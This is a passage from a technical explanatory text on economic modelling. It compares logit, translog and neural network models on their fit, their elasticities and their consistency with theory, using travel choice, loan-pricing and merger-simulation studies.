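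Flexible equations can also fit the data well and still contradict economics. Suppose a crop's yield rises with fertiliser as $1-e^{-x}$, and the data cover $x$ from 0 to 3. The best-fitting quadratic captures over 99% of the variation in this curve, but it peaks at about $x=2.6$, within the range of the data, and implies that adding fertiliser beyond that point reduces the yield. At $x=6$ it predicts a yield of −0.6, when the true yield is almost 1.

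The best-known flexible form in economics is the translog, which is quadratic in logarithms. For a firm that buys labour at wage $w$ and capital at price $r$, the cost of producing a given output is

$$\ln C = \text{constant} + a\ln w + (1-a)\ln r + \tfrac12\,b\,\big(\ln\tfrac{w}{r}\big)^2.$$

The slope of log cost in $\ln w$ is labour's share of total cost, $s = a + b\ln(w/r)$. Theory requires the cost to be positive, to rise with each price, and to be concave in prices. *The demand for road transport in China* (2016) lists these conditions as positivity, monotonicity and curvature. Concavity rules out a firm that hires more labour because the wage has risen. For this cost function, it reduces to $b \le s(1-s)$.

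If $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.15$ and both prices start at 1, labour's share is 0.3 and $s(1-s) = 0.21$, so the condition holds. Once the wage falls below about 46% of the price of capital, the share is under 0.184 and the condition fails. Below about 14%, the share is negative. Any nonzero $b$ has this problem, because the share is linear in $\ln(w/r)$ and must leave the range from 0 to 1 at some prices. Setting $b = 0$ satisfies theory at all prices but gives the Cobb–Douglas form, in which cost shares never change.

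Diewert and Wales, in *Flexible Functional Forms and Global Curvature Conditions*, report that estimated flexible forms frequently violate the curvature conditions and that methods for imposing these conditions locally often disappoint. They propose forms that are concave at all prices and apply them to US manufacturing. *A Comparison of the Performance of Flexible Functional Forms* measures the size of the price region in which each form is well behaved. The size of that region would be equally sensible to report for a network.

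*Frequentist properties of Bayesian inequality tests* (2016) points out that the translog is still parametric, so a curvature violation may come from the equation and does not show that firms behave irrationally. Economists who find a rising demand curve in a neural network face the same problem, but they have to search the network point by point, whereas one inequality shows where a translog fails.

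### London and Chicago

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, compared logit models with neural networks on 81,086 trips in London and 20,796 in Chicago. Travellers chose between driving, public transport, cycling and walking. The logit has about 30 parameters, and each network has at most 40,000. The logit's utilities are linear in time and cost. One network computes each mode's utility separately, so, as in the logit, a slower car journey raises the probabilities of all other modes by the same percentage. Another, the attention network, lets the modes' utilities depend on one another. The table shows results for the London test data, with elasticities averaged over trips.

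| London | logit | separate utilities | attention network |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss per trip | 0.751 | 0.699 | 0.696 |
| correct predictions | 71.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| driving, driving time | −1.06 | −1.12 | −1.07 |
| driving, driving cost | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| public transport, time | −0.77 | −0.94 | −1.22 |
| walking, walking time | −8.96 | −4.46 | −4.27 |
| median value of driving time, per hour | £39.68 | £28.56 | £121.05 |
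| trips with a usable value of driving time | 100% | 13.8% | 34.3% |

For driving time, the logit does as well as any other model. Its elasticity of −1.06 is within 0.06 of both networks' estimates, so a planner who only wanted to know how congestion affects driving would gain nothing from using a network with 40,000 parameters. In Chicago, the logit's elasticity of −0.54 lies between the networks' estimates, which range from −0.33 to −0.72, so choosing a different network can change the estimate more than replacing the logit with a network.

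For walking, the logit's elasticity is twice the networks'. A logit with linear utility makes the elasticity grow in proportion to the length of the walk. The average walk in the data would take 68 minutes and the longest over nine hours, so trips that nobody would make on foot dominate the logit's average elasticity. The networks' smaller figure probably reflects a curve that flattens out as walks get longer.

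The last row gives the share of trips for which more time and more cost both lower the utility of driving. With separate utilities, the share is only 13.8%, so the median of £28.56 describes a small and unrepresentative minority. One likely reason is that the data contain little information about the effect of cost alone, since driving cost less than £1.30 on three-quarters of the trips and fuel costs rise with distance, as travel time does. The logit's 100% is not evidence that the model is right, because its linear equation applies the same two negative coefficients to every trip, which guarantees a positive value of time even where the data contain little information.

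Other studies of travel choice report the same contrast. In *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025), a logit valued travel time at \$12.64, while a general-purpose network gave negative median values for both car and public transport. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) finds that fully connected networks predict New York travel choices about as well as a more structured model but imply that many people would pay to travel longer. In *DeepLogit*, one unconstrained network predicted that routes became more attractive as the fare rose from just above the S\$0.92 minimum.

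### Fifty published elasticities

Economists often regress the logarithm of an outcome on the logarithm of a price or tax and read the coefficient as an elasticity. Munroe, Newton and Shah (2026), in *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias*, tested how far this can mislead when people respond differently. The regression estimates the plain average of people's elasticities, but a finance ministry needs the elasticity of total income. That elasticity, like the elasticity of total demand, gives more weight to people who contribute more to the total. If two taxpayers have incomes of \$1,000 and \$10,000, and their elasticities with respect to the share of income they keep after tax are 0.3 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.2 but the elasticity of their total income is about 0.12.

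To correct the regression coefficient, Munroe and colleagues keep the log equation and train a network on its residual, $u$. The network estimates $E[e^u|x,z]$, and the average slope of the logarithm of this expectation is the amount to add to the coefficient. They debias the result with the kind of correction described earlier and use cross-fitting. They then re-estimated 50 results published in five leading economics journals in 2020.

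For 32 of the 50 results, the new estimate did not differ significantly from the one produced by the published kind of regression. Of the other 18 estimates, eight grew in absolute size, six shrank and four changed sign. The median gap among the 18 was 96% of the original coefficient. Eight of the 50 new estimates were larger than 5 in absolute value, which Munroe and colleagues attribute to unstable machine learning. Without those eight, 16 of 42 results differed significantly and the median gap was 65%.

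These results give some support to both sides. Nearly two-thirds of the simple regressions passed, although some may have passed only because the new estimates have wide intervals. There were too many failures to attribute to chance, since a 5% test would reject about two or three correct results in 50. However, not all the failures are errors of functional form. If each person has their own constant elasticity, the log equation is correct but describes the average person, whereas the network describes the total.

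### What each approach gives up

More data reduce a network's approximation error but do not correct an equation with the wrong functional form, which is the main argument for networks. On the Chicago data, the best network cut the loss from 0.749 to 0.646. Sirignano and colleagues say that their network eliminates the bias of a misspecified linear model, but penalties and early stopping introduce other biases by distorting a network's slopes.

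In small samples, choosing the functional form in advance usually works better than using a network. If the equation is right, four times as much data halves the error in a slope, however many variables there are. For an unknown smooth function of five variables, halving the error takes 512 times as much data in the worst case. Even a wrong equation can give more accurate slopes than a network. If a straight line's slope is off by 0.2 and has a standard error of 0.1, its typical error is 0.22. An unbiased network whose slopes vary by 0.5 between samples does worse, and the elasticities from the Singapore networks varied by far more than 0.5 from retraining alone.

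Outside the range of the data, both approaches extrapolate according to their functional form. A ReLU network is linear past its last kink, a tanh network levels off, and a quadratic reverses direction. Only knowledge from beyond the data can justify any of these shapes. Crane-Droesch (2017), in *Semiparametric panel data models using neural networks*, uses such knowledge to predict corn yields in the American Midwest. The model uses a network for the effects of weather. It uses a parametric time trend for improving technology, because yields in future years will lie outside the range of past ones.

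Crane-Droesch also tested the method on simulated data with a noise variance of 400. In the first design, the network's squared error on the latest periods was 668, compared with 1,212 for a linear regression that also had a separate intercept for each unit. The simulated outcome depends on the logarithm of a standard normal density in five variables, which equals a constant minus half the sum of their squares. A researcher who had thought to add the five squared terms to the regression would have had the exact equation and an error close to 400.

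Finding the right terms usually takes several attempts, and this is the weakest point of the older practice. Ten variables have 55 possible squares and products, which gives $2^{55}$ possible combinations. A researcher who tries 20 unrelated terms, each irrelevant, has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant at the 5% level. The published standard error does not account for the other 19. Choosing a network also involves searching, but a computer does most of it by a stated rule. Zhou and colleagues compared 370 specifications by cross-validation and kept the test data aside. Only one of the 370 was an ordinary logit, and it had no logarithms, squares or products, so its gap in fit exaggerates what a careful logit modeller would lose.

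Choosing a functional form imposes assumptions that data can reject. The logit, for example, assumes that when one alternative changes, the probabilities of all the others change by the same percentage. In London, a nested logit, which relaxes this assumption, reduced the loss only from 0.7508 to 0.7504. A fully connected network imposes almost no such assumptions. If it produces a rising demand curve, the cause may be a real pattern in the data, a lack of data or an accident of training.

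The small table of coefficients is also easier to publish, discuss and compare with earlier work, but it is harder to understand than it looks. Munroe and colleagues found that 36.6% of the 416 articles in those five journals in 2020 included a regression with a logged outcome. About 70% of those articles interpreted the coefficients as percentage changes in the ordinary mean, which such a regression does not generally estimate.

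### Using a network to check the equation

A researcher can also keep the equation and use a network to look for faults in it. This requires less of the network than reading its slopes does, because the network only has to find something the equation missed. The sample needs three parts: one to train the network and fit the equation, one to test the equation, and one to estimate the final version.

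The simplest check compares the two models' errors on the second part. Letting each mode's utility curve separately achieved 95% of the attention network's improvement over the logit in London, and 78% of the best network's improvement in Chicago. So the London logit would gain mainly from curved terms for time and cost, and little from a more elaborate pattern of substitution between modes. To allow for chance, Zhou and colleagues resampled the test households 5,000 times and found that, in London, none of their networks with linked utilities was significantly better than the one with separate utilities.

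The next check uses the residuals. If the equation is correct, its error has a mean of zero at every $x$, so any function of $x$ is uncorrelated with it, as the lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression* explain. Specification tests differ in which functions they use, and a network trained on the first part of the sample is a good candidate. On the second part, one regresses $y$ on the original terms plus the network's prediction and tests whether the prediction's coefficient is zero. If the network learned nothing useful, the test has little power, but it still rejects a correct equation only about 5% of the time.

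For data from $y = x^2$ with a noise variance of 1, the straight line's slope is zero and its t-statistic is uninformative. If we add the prediction of a network that has learned the curve to the regression, the prediction's expected t-statistic is about 3 with 100 test observations and 9 with 1,000. The test would have found the relationship that Sirignano and colleagues say the linear model misses.

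The third check shows what to change in the equation by plotting the network's sensitivities against the slopes the equation assumes, ideally for several retrained networks to show how much they vary. In the London logit, every extra minute of walking lowers utility by the same amount. If the networks' slopes instead shrink in inverse proportion to walking time, the equation should use the logarithm of walking time. If the slopes differ between old and young travellers, it should include the product of walking time and age. Slopes that vary from one retraining to the next don't justify changing the equation.

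After revising the functional form, the researcher should estimate the final coefficients and standard errors on the third part of the sample alone, because the first two parts suggested the new terms and can no longer test them fairly. This makes the estimates less precise, and with a few hundred observations they may be too imprecise. In that case, it is better to choose the form from theory and report a short list of alternatives.

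With very large samples the problem is reversed, because a residual test detects even trivial curvature. On 3.5 billion loan-months, it would reject any equation with 30 parameters. The researcher then has to check whether revising the equation changes the estimate of interest. If adding curved terms moved the London elasticity of driving with respect to driving time from −1.06 to −1.10, the original logit would be good enough for estimating that elasticity, even if the test rejected it decisively.

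## Networks with economic structure built in

A researcher can also specify the part of the model that comes from economic theory and let a network learn the rest. Economists have a theory of how people choose between options at given prices, for example, but that theory doesn't specify how price sensitivity varies with age, income or past borrowing. *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2026) develops this approach for a wide class of models.

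### A logit whose coefficients are functions

Farrell and colleagues start from an ordinary parametric model with a loss $\ell(y,t,\theta)$, where $y$ is the outcome, $t$ is the variable of interest, such as a price, and $\theta$ is a short list of parameters. The usual approach estimates one $\theta$ for everybody, but Farrell and colleagues replace $\theta$ with $\theta(x)$, so that each parameter is a function of a person's observed characteristics $x$. They choose the functions that minimize the average loss over the sample.

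The network takes only $x$ as input, and its hidden layers end in one output per parameter. A fixed last layer combines these outputs with $t$ according to the economic model. Price never enters the hidden layers, so the response to price always has the shape the researcher chose.

For a loan offered at interest rate $r$, the logit version is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a(x)+b(x)\,r)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} = p-y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = (p-y)\,r.$$

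Fitting an ordinary logit means adjusting $a$ and $b$ directly, using the two derivatives of the loss. Here the software backpropagates those derivatives through the hidden layers to adjust the weights that produce $a(x)$ and $b(x)$.

Suppose that 8% of customers of some type apply when offered a rate of 5%, and 6% apply when offered 10%. The log-odds are −2.44 and −2.75, so $b = -0.062$ per percentage point and $a = -2.13$. The model then predicts that 5.3% would apply at a rate of 12%, even if no customer of this type was offered that rate.

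The economic quantities follow from the two functions. The slope is $b(x)\,p(1-p)$ and the elasticity is $b(x)\,r\,(1-p)$, which is −0.46 for these customers at a rate of 8%. When $r$ is the price of a product, willingness to pay is the price at which $a + br = 0$, or $-a/b$. A buyer with $a = 3$ and $b = -0.5$ per dollar would pay \$6. (Farrell and colleagues print this ratio as $b/a$, which is upside down and lacks the minus sign.)

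Unlike a network's weights, $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ have a meaning, and the data can determine them, but only if similar people face different prices. If every customer of one type had received a rate of 8%, the data would determine only $a + 8b$ for that type.

The fixed layer also reduces how much the network has to learn. Farrell and colleagues prove an error bound like the one for ordinary deep networks, except that price no longer slows convergence, because the equation already specifies how price enters the model.

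### Loan offers in South Africa

The application uses a field experiment that Marianne Bertrand and co-authors published in 2010. A South African lender mailed offers of short-term loans with randomly chosen interest rates and advertising content. Farrell and colleagues analyse 40,507 high-risk customers, of whom 2,371 applied for a loan. Their network has two hidden layers of ten units. The intercept $a$ depends on eight customer characteristics and eleven features of the advertisement. Farrell and colleagues assume that advertising doesn't change how people respond to the interest rate, so $b$ depends only on the customer characteristics.

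At the average offer of 8.4% a month, another percentage point lowers the share of customers who apply by 0.263 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.173 to 0.354. This estimate is debiased as described earlier, with 20-fold cross-fitting. With about 5.9% of customers applying, the elasticity is roughly −0.4. A simple model without heterogeneity, fitted to the same customers, gives 0.25 points, so using the network changed the average slope very little.

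The network also estimates how customers vary around that average. Farrell and colleagues find considerable differences and use them to calculate the most profitable rate for each customer. They assume that the probability of default depends only on the rate, since 280 defaults are too few to estimate a richer model. The most profitable rates average 14.3%, with an interval from 13.3% to 15.3%. Expected profit is 4.95 cents per dollar offered, with an interval from 4.61 to 5.30.

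These pricing results depend on the logit much more than the average slope does. The best rates are far above the average offer, so predicted demand there depends heavily on the assumed S-shape. The profit figure also includes a 1% monthly return on money that nobody borrows. On a four-month loan, that return alone would be nearly 4 of the 4.95 cents. The spread of the fitted slopes reflects both real differences between customers and estimation error, so a lender that sets rates from these slopes will tend to overcharge customers whose sensitivity it has underestimated. Farrell and colleagues accept that a firm charging its estimated best rates would earn a different profit than if it knew the true best rates.

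They defend the logit with a comparison on the same data, using only the interest rate and the decision to apply. Within the range of the offers, a logit, a smoothed random forest and two neural networks all gave plausible demand curves. Outside it, the forest's predicted demand stays flat, so predicted revenue grows without limit and the best interest rate is infinite. A neural network also drifted away from the logit there. The logit gave a finite best rate, but any logit with a negative slope must, so this does not show that the logit is right about demand at high rates. Still, a lender has to assume some shape for demand at those rates, and it is better to choose one deliberately than to accept whatever the software produces.

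### Keeping part of the utility linear

Transport researchers have built similar models for choices between several alternatives. In 2020 Brian Sifringer, Virginie Lurkin and Alexandre Alahi proposed a learning-augmented logit, in which the utility of alternative $k$ is

$$V_k = \beta_c\,\text{cost}_k + \beta_t\,\text{time}_k + g_k(z).$$

The network $g$ handles the other variables, $z$. Everyone still has the same value of time, $\beta_t/\beta_c$, as in an ordinary logit. In TasteNet (Han and colleagues, 2022), a network computes the coefficients on cost and time from each person's characteristics, and the signs of those coefficients are fixed in advance. TasteNet is close to Farrell and colleagues' logit with several alternatives.

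The partly linear form identifies the cost coefficient only if cost cannot be computed from the network's inputs, $z$. Suppose that driving costs £0.20 per kilometre and $z$ includes distance. Then $-0.3\,\text{cost}$ equals $-0.1\,\text{cost} - 0.04\,\text{distance}$. The network can absorb any part of the cost effect without changing the predictions, so the data do not determine the cost coefficient or the value of time calculated from it.

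Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, encountered this problem with tabular foundation models. These large networks, such as TabPFN and Mitra, are trained in advance on many tables and predict outcomes in a new table from the examples in it, without further training. The study, which is unrelated to the one in Singapore, audits such models for economic validity by raising one alternative's cost by 1% of its observed range and checking whether the probability of choosing it falls. The audit also computes the implied willingness to pay and checks whether the model gives any probability to alternatives that a person did not have.

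The worst results came from 6,362 survey choices between wearable devices. Raising the price lowered predicted demand in only 41% of cases for TabPFN and 46% for Mitra. TabPFN's predictions implied a willingness to pay for useful functions of −\$10.50, compared with +\$42.30 in a logit. When the price of one device rose by 10%, TabPFN predicted that the device's market share would rise by 4.4 points, while the logit predicted a fall of 4.8 points. TabPFN did better on Swissmetro, a survey of intercity travel, where it got the direction right in 96% of cases.

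To fix this, Wang and colleagues add the pretrained model's predicted probabilities to the logit's utility through a small network. They fit the logit first, freeze its coefficients, and then train the small network. When a researcher changes the cost, the pretrained predictions stay at their old values, so the value of time is exactly the logit's. The table compares the share of choices predicted correctly and the value of time for this two-stage version and a version that fits everything at once, both using Mitra's predictions.

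| | Swissmetro, correct | value of time, CHF per hour | London, correct | value of driving time, £ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit | 63.6% | 91.6 | 70.8% | 39.0 |
| TasteNet | 70.2% | 73.8 | 72.4% | 25.1 |
| logit with predictions, fitted jointly | 77.5% | 83.8 | 74.0% | 11.6 |
| logit with predictions, two stages | 76.2% | 91.6 | 72.9% | 39.0 |
| Mitra alone | 77.7% | | 74.2% | |

Some of the gains on Swissmetro arise because each respondent made nine choices and the same people appear in the training and test data. When Wang and colleagues tested on new respondents, Mitra's lead over the logit shrank from 14 points to 5, and the two-stage model's lead shrank from about 13 to 6.

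Joint fitting ran into the problem with distance and cost. Across all datasets and both pretrained models, the cost coefficient typically fell to between 0% and 17% of the logit's, and reached its limit of zero in 16 of 50 repetitions. Freezing the coefficients prevents this, but the logit is fitted before the network has accounted for anything, so any omitted-variable bias in its cost coefficient remains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the first stage carry over into every value of time.

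The two-stage model also gives two answers to a question such as what a 10% rise in rail fares will do. If the pretrained predictions are held fixed, the model gives a weaker version of the logit's response. If the pretrained model instead receives the new fare as an input, its predictions change too. On Swissmetro, the response is then 2.6 to 8.3 times as large, and the typical value of time moves by 10% to 38%. The guarantee therefore applies to the slopes that the researcher reports, but not to the same model's forecasts after the fare changes.

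### Networks that can slope only one way

A monotone network fixes only the direction of a response. To keep predicted sales from rising with price, the researcher uses increasing activation functions, allows only non-positive weights on price where it enters the network, and allows only non-negative weights on every later connection that carries its influence. If all the units are ReLUs, however, predicted sales must also be convex in price, which rules out demand that is flat at low prices and drops at higher ones. Monotone networks therefore mix ReLUs with concave versions of them and with S-shaped units.

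Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues (2026), in *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity*, built such a network at Walmart from more than a billion rows of monthly sales data. It predicts an item's sales in one month from that month's price, stock levels, competitors' prices and the season. They feed price in near the output because the network became insensitive to it when they fed it in at the start. On three later months, the network's weighted percentage error was 30.9%, compared with 35.9% for boosted trees with the same sign restriction and 36.1% for a regression-based method. For items with known elasticities, the average errors in the elasticity were 0.36, 0.42 and 0.43, in the same order. They do not describe how they measured the known elasticities, so it is hard to tell how much this comparison proves.

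They impose the restriction because, in their data, sales often fail to rise when the price falls, so unrestricted models estimate positive elasticities. They attribute this to seasonal demand and shoppers' preferences. But if high demand pushes up both prices and sales, a sign restriction only hides the problem. In the market example from the section on causal effects, the regression function can slope upwards at 0.6 when the true demand curve has a slope of −1. The best non-increasing fit to a rising line is a flat one, so a monotone network would give an elasticity of zero, which satisfies the restriction but is still wrong.

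The restriction may also be incomplete, because the Walmart network takes the percentage change in price since an earlier month as a separate input. If that input passes through the ordinary layers, a higher price can still raise predicted sales.

Sign restrictions can also reduce accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a monotone network correctly predicted 52.6% of the London choices, 18 percentage points below the logit. It did slightly better than the logit on the wearable-device data, so the loss in London may come from that particular design.

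### Demand for many products from one function

With several products, theory also restricts the slopes across products. If shoppers maximise utility and the products take up a small part of their budgets, there is a function $S(p)$, the consumer surplus at prices $p$, that generates every demand:

$$q_i = -\frac{\partial S}{\partial p_i} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial q_i}{\partial p_j} = -\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial p_i\,\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial q_j}{\partial p_i}.$$

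Economists call demands of this kind integrable, because one can integrate them back to a utility function. The logit is an example, with $S = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\sum_j e^{v_j-\alpha p_j}$ and cross-price slopes $\alpha s_i s_j$. A researcher can replace this formula for $S$ with a smooth network and differentiate the network to obtain all the demands. If the network is also convex in prices, which requires weight restrictions like those of a monotone network, no product's demand rises with its own price.

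Symmetry halves the number of cross-price slopes to estimate, from 9,900 to 4,950 for a hundred products. The restriction is also easy to check using elasticities. If $E_{ij}$ is the elasticity of product $i$'s unit sales with respect to product $j$'s price, symmetry requires $E_{ij}\,p_iq_i = E_{ji}\,p_jq_j$. Suppose a leading beer brings in \$1,000 a week in revenue and a small one brings in \$100. If the small beer's unit sales rise by 1% when the leading beer's price rises by 1%, the leading beer's unit sales should rise by only 0.1% when the small one's price rises by 1%.

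Imposing symmetry has a drawback, because real sales data may violate it for reasons other than estimation error. For example, shoppers stock up during promotions, and large purchases leave them with less to spend on everything else.

The network that Heredia and Roncel fitted to supermarket beer sales is integrable only in a weaker sense. Its elasticities for each product are the derivatives of one smooth function, which rules out contradictions that can arise when a model outputs elasticities directly. For example, such a model might give product 1 an own-price elasticity of −2 when product 2 is cheap and −1 when product 2 is expensive, but no response to product 2's price. It would then predict that a shop loses 17% of product 1's sales if it raises product 1's price by 10% and then makes product 2 expensive, but only 9% if it makes the same changes in the opposite order, even though the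 final prices are the same.

Heredia and Roncel point out that any smooth network that predicts sales avoids this automatically, so the property takes no extra work and adds no economic structure. Their network estimates the effect of beer A's price on beer B separately from the reverse effect, without imposing symmetry. Their evaluation covers five beers, with a median cross-price elasticity of 0.30.

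As a rough consistency check, an own-price elasticity near −2 and four cross-price elasticities near 0.3 imply that raising all five prices by 1% would lower each beer's sales by about 0.8%. Heredia and Roncel cite estimated elasticities of −0.13 to −0.22 for whole types of beer in the same supermarkets. Some gap is to be expected, because drinkers can switch to beers outside the five. Estimating the model on all the beers in a store would show whether the gap closes.

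### Relaxing an assumption about firms

Competition authorities often simulate a merger before deciding whether to allow it. They estimate demand, assume how firms set prices, and solve for the prices the merged firm would choose. The usual assumption is Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets its prices to maximise its profit, taking its rivals' prices as given. In *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI*, Chiang, Collison and colleagues (2025) keep the demand model and the requirement that prices and market shares be consistent, but replace the assumed pricing rule with a network that gives each price as a function of market shares, costs and who owns which product.

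Prices and shares determine each other, so the network cannot be trained on squared error. Instead, two networks train against each other. One represents a pricing rule, and the other searches for a function of the instruments that is correlated with the rule's errors. The pricing rule is good when the second network finds no such function.

In simulations with known pricing behaviour, they trained the model on markets with two or three firms and then merged two firms. The table shows the mean squared errors of the predicted prices.

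| true behaviour | network | Bertrand | monopoly | prices equal to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand | 0.27 | correct model | 26.26 | 1.80 |
| partial collusion | 0.24 | 15.19 | 1.55 | 3.57 |

They then applied it to the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways, on routes where the number of carriers fell from three to two. Prices on these routes rose by 2.9% relative to unaffected routes. The network predicted an average increase of 2.2%. The Bertrand model predicted 6.7%, mainly because it predicted increases of up to 40% on a few routes. The mean squared error of the predicted prices was 67 for the network and 366 for the Bertrand model, or typical errors of about \$8 and \$19.

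This is better evidence than most of the other studies offer, because Chiang and colleagues could compare the predictions with what happened after the merger. The airline result would be more convincing if it were compared with a forecast of no change, which should also do well when prices rise by only 3%. The instruments are also open to question. For example, Chiang and colleagues assume that the share of nonstop flights affects demand but not costs, although a connecting trip needs an extra take-off and landing. They also warn that the method may be unreliable for mergers that would create market structures not seen in the data.

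### Slopes that look right

In all these models, the built-in structure can make a wrong slope look right. In the London data, four models give values of driving time ranging from £11.60 to £39.00 an hour. All four pass the test that demand falls with cost in every case, but they were built to pass it, so the test cannot show which value is correct. Similarly, an elasticity near −2 from Heredia and Roncel's network is weak evidence for that value, because they tuned the network towards it.

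Imposing the wrong equation can also make customers who respond identically appear to differ. Suppose every customer has the same log-odds of taking a loan, $-2 - 0.005r^2$, with $r$ in per cent, so the slope is $-0.01r$. If a lender offers safe customers rates around 5% and risky customers rates around 10%, a logit with log-odds $a(x) + b(x)r$ finds slopes of about −0.05 and −0.10. The risky customers seem twice as sensitive to the rate, although everyone would respond identically to the same offer. A sign check would not catch the mistake, because both slopes are negative.

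Researchers can relax these restrictions and test them. In this example, one could add a term $c(x)\,r^2$ to the logit, or compare the logit with an unrestricted network, as in the previous section. If the lender offers both groups overlapping rates, the curvature will be visible in the data. Farrell and colleagues suggest testing their kind of model against an unrestricted function of $x$ and $t$, but leave the theory of such a test to future work. They also argue that structure should come from economic theory and that researchers do not usually diagnose it from data. Their argument is reasonable for rates far outside the data, where no test is possible. Within the range of the data, researchers should be more willing to test the structure, since they could learn a good deal about the shape of the curve from 40,507 customers with 46 different rates.

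Researchers can test a sign restriction by comparing the restricted network with an unrestricted one. If the restriction noticeably worsens the fit, something is wrong, possibly with the data rather than the restriction. They can test symmetry across products the same way, using a network that doesn't impose it.

These tests compare a model with the regression function, so they cannot detect when that function differs from the causal effect. They can even reject a correct causal model. In the market example where demand and supply shocks have equal variance, a flat line predicts the quantity best. The true demand curve, with its slope of −1, has twice the squared error, so a test on held-out data would decisively reject it in favour of the flat line.

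Structures such as a logit layer, a sign restriction or a potential function limit the answers a network can give, but none of them identifies a causal effect, which still requires suitable variation in the data. Chiang and colleagues use instruments for this, and Heredia and Roncel state that their elasticities are not causal. The South African slopes are causal because the lender set interest rates at random. The simple model's average slope, which was almost the same, is also causal for this reason.
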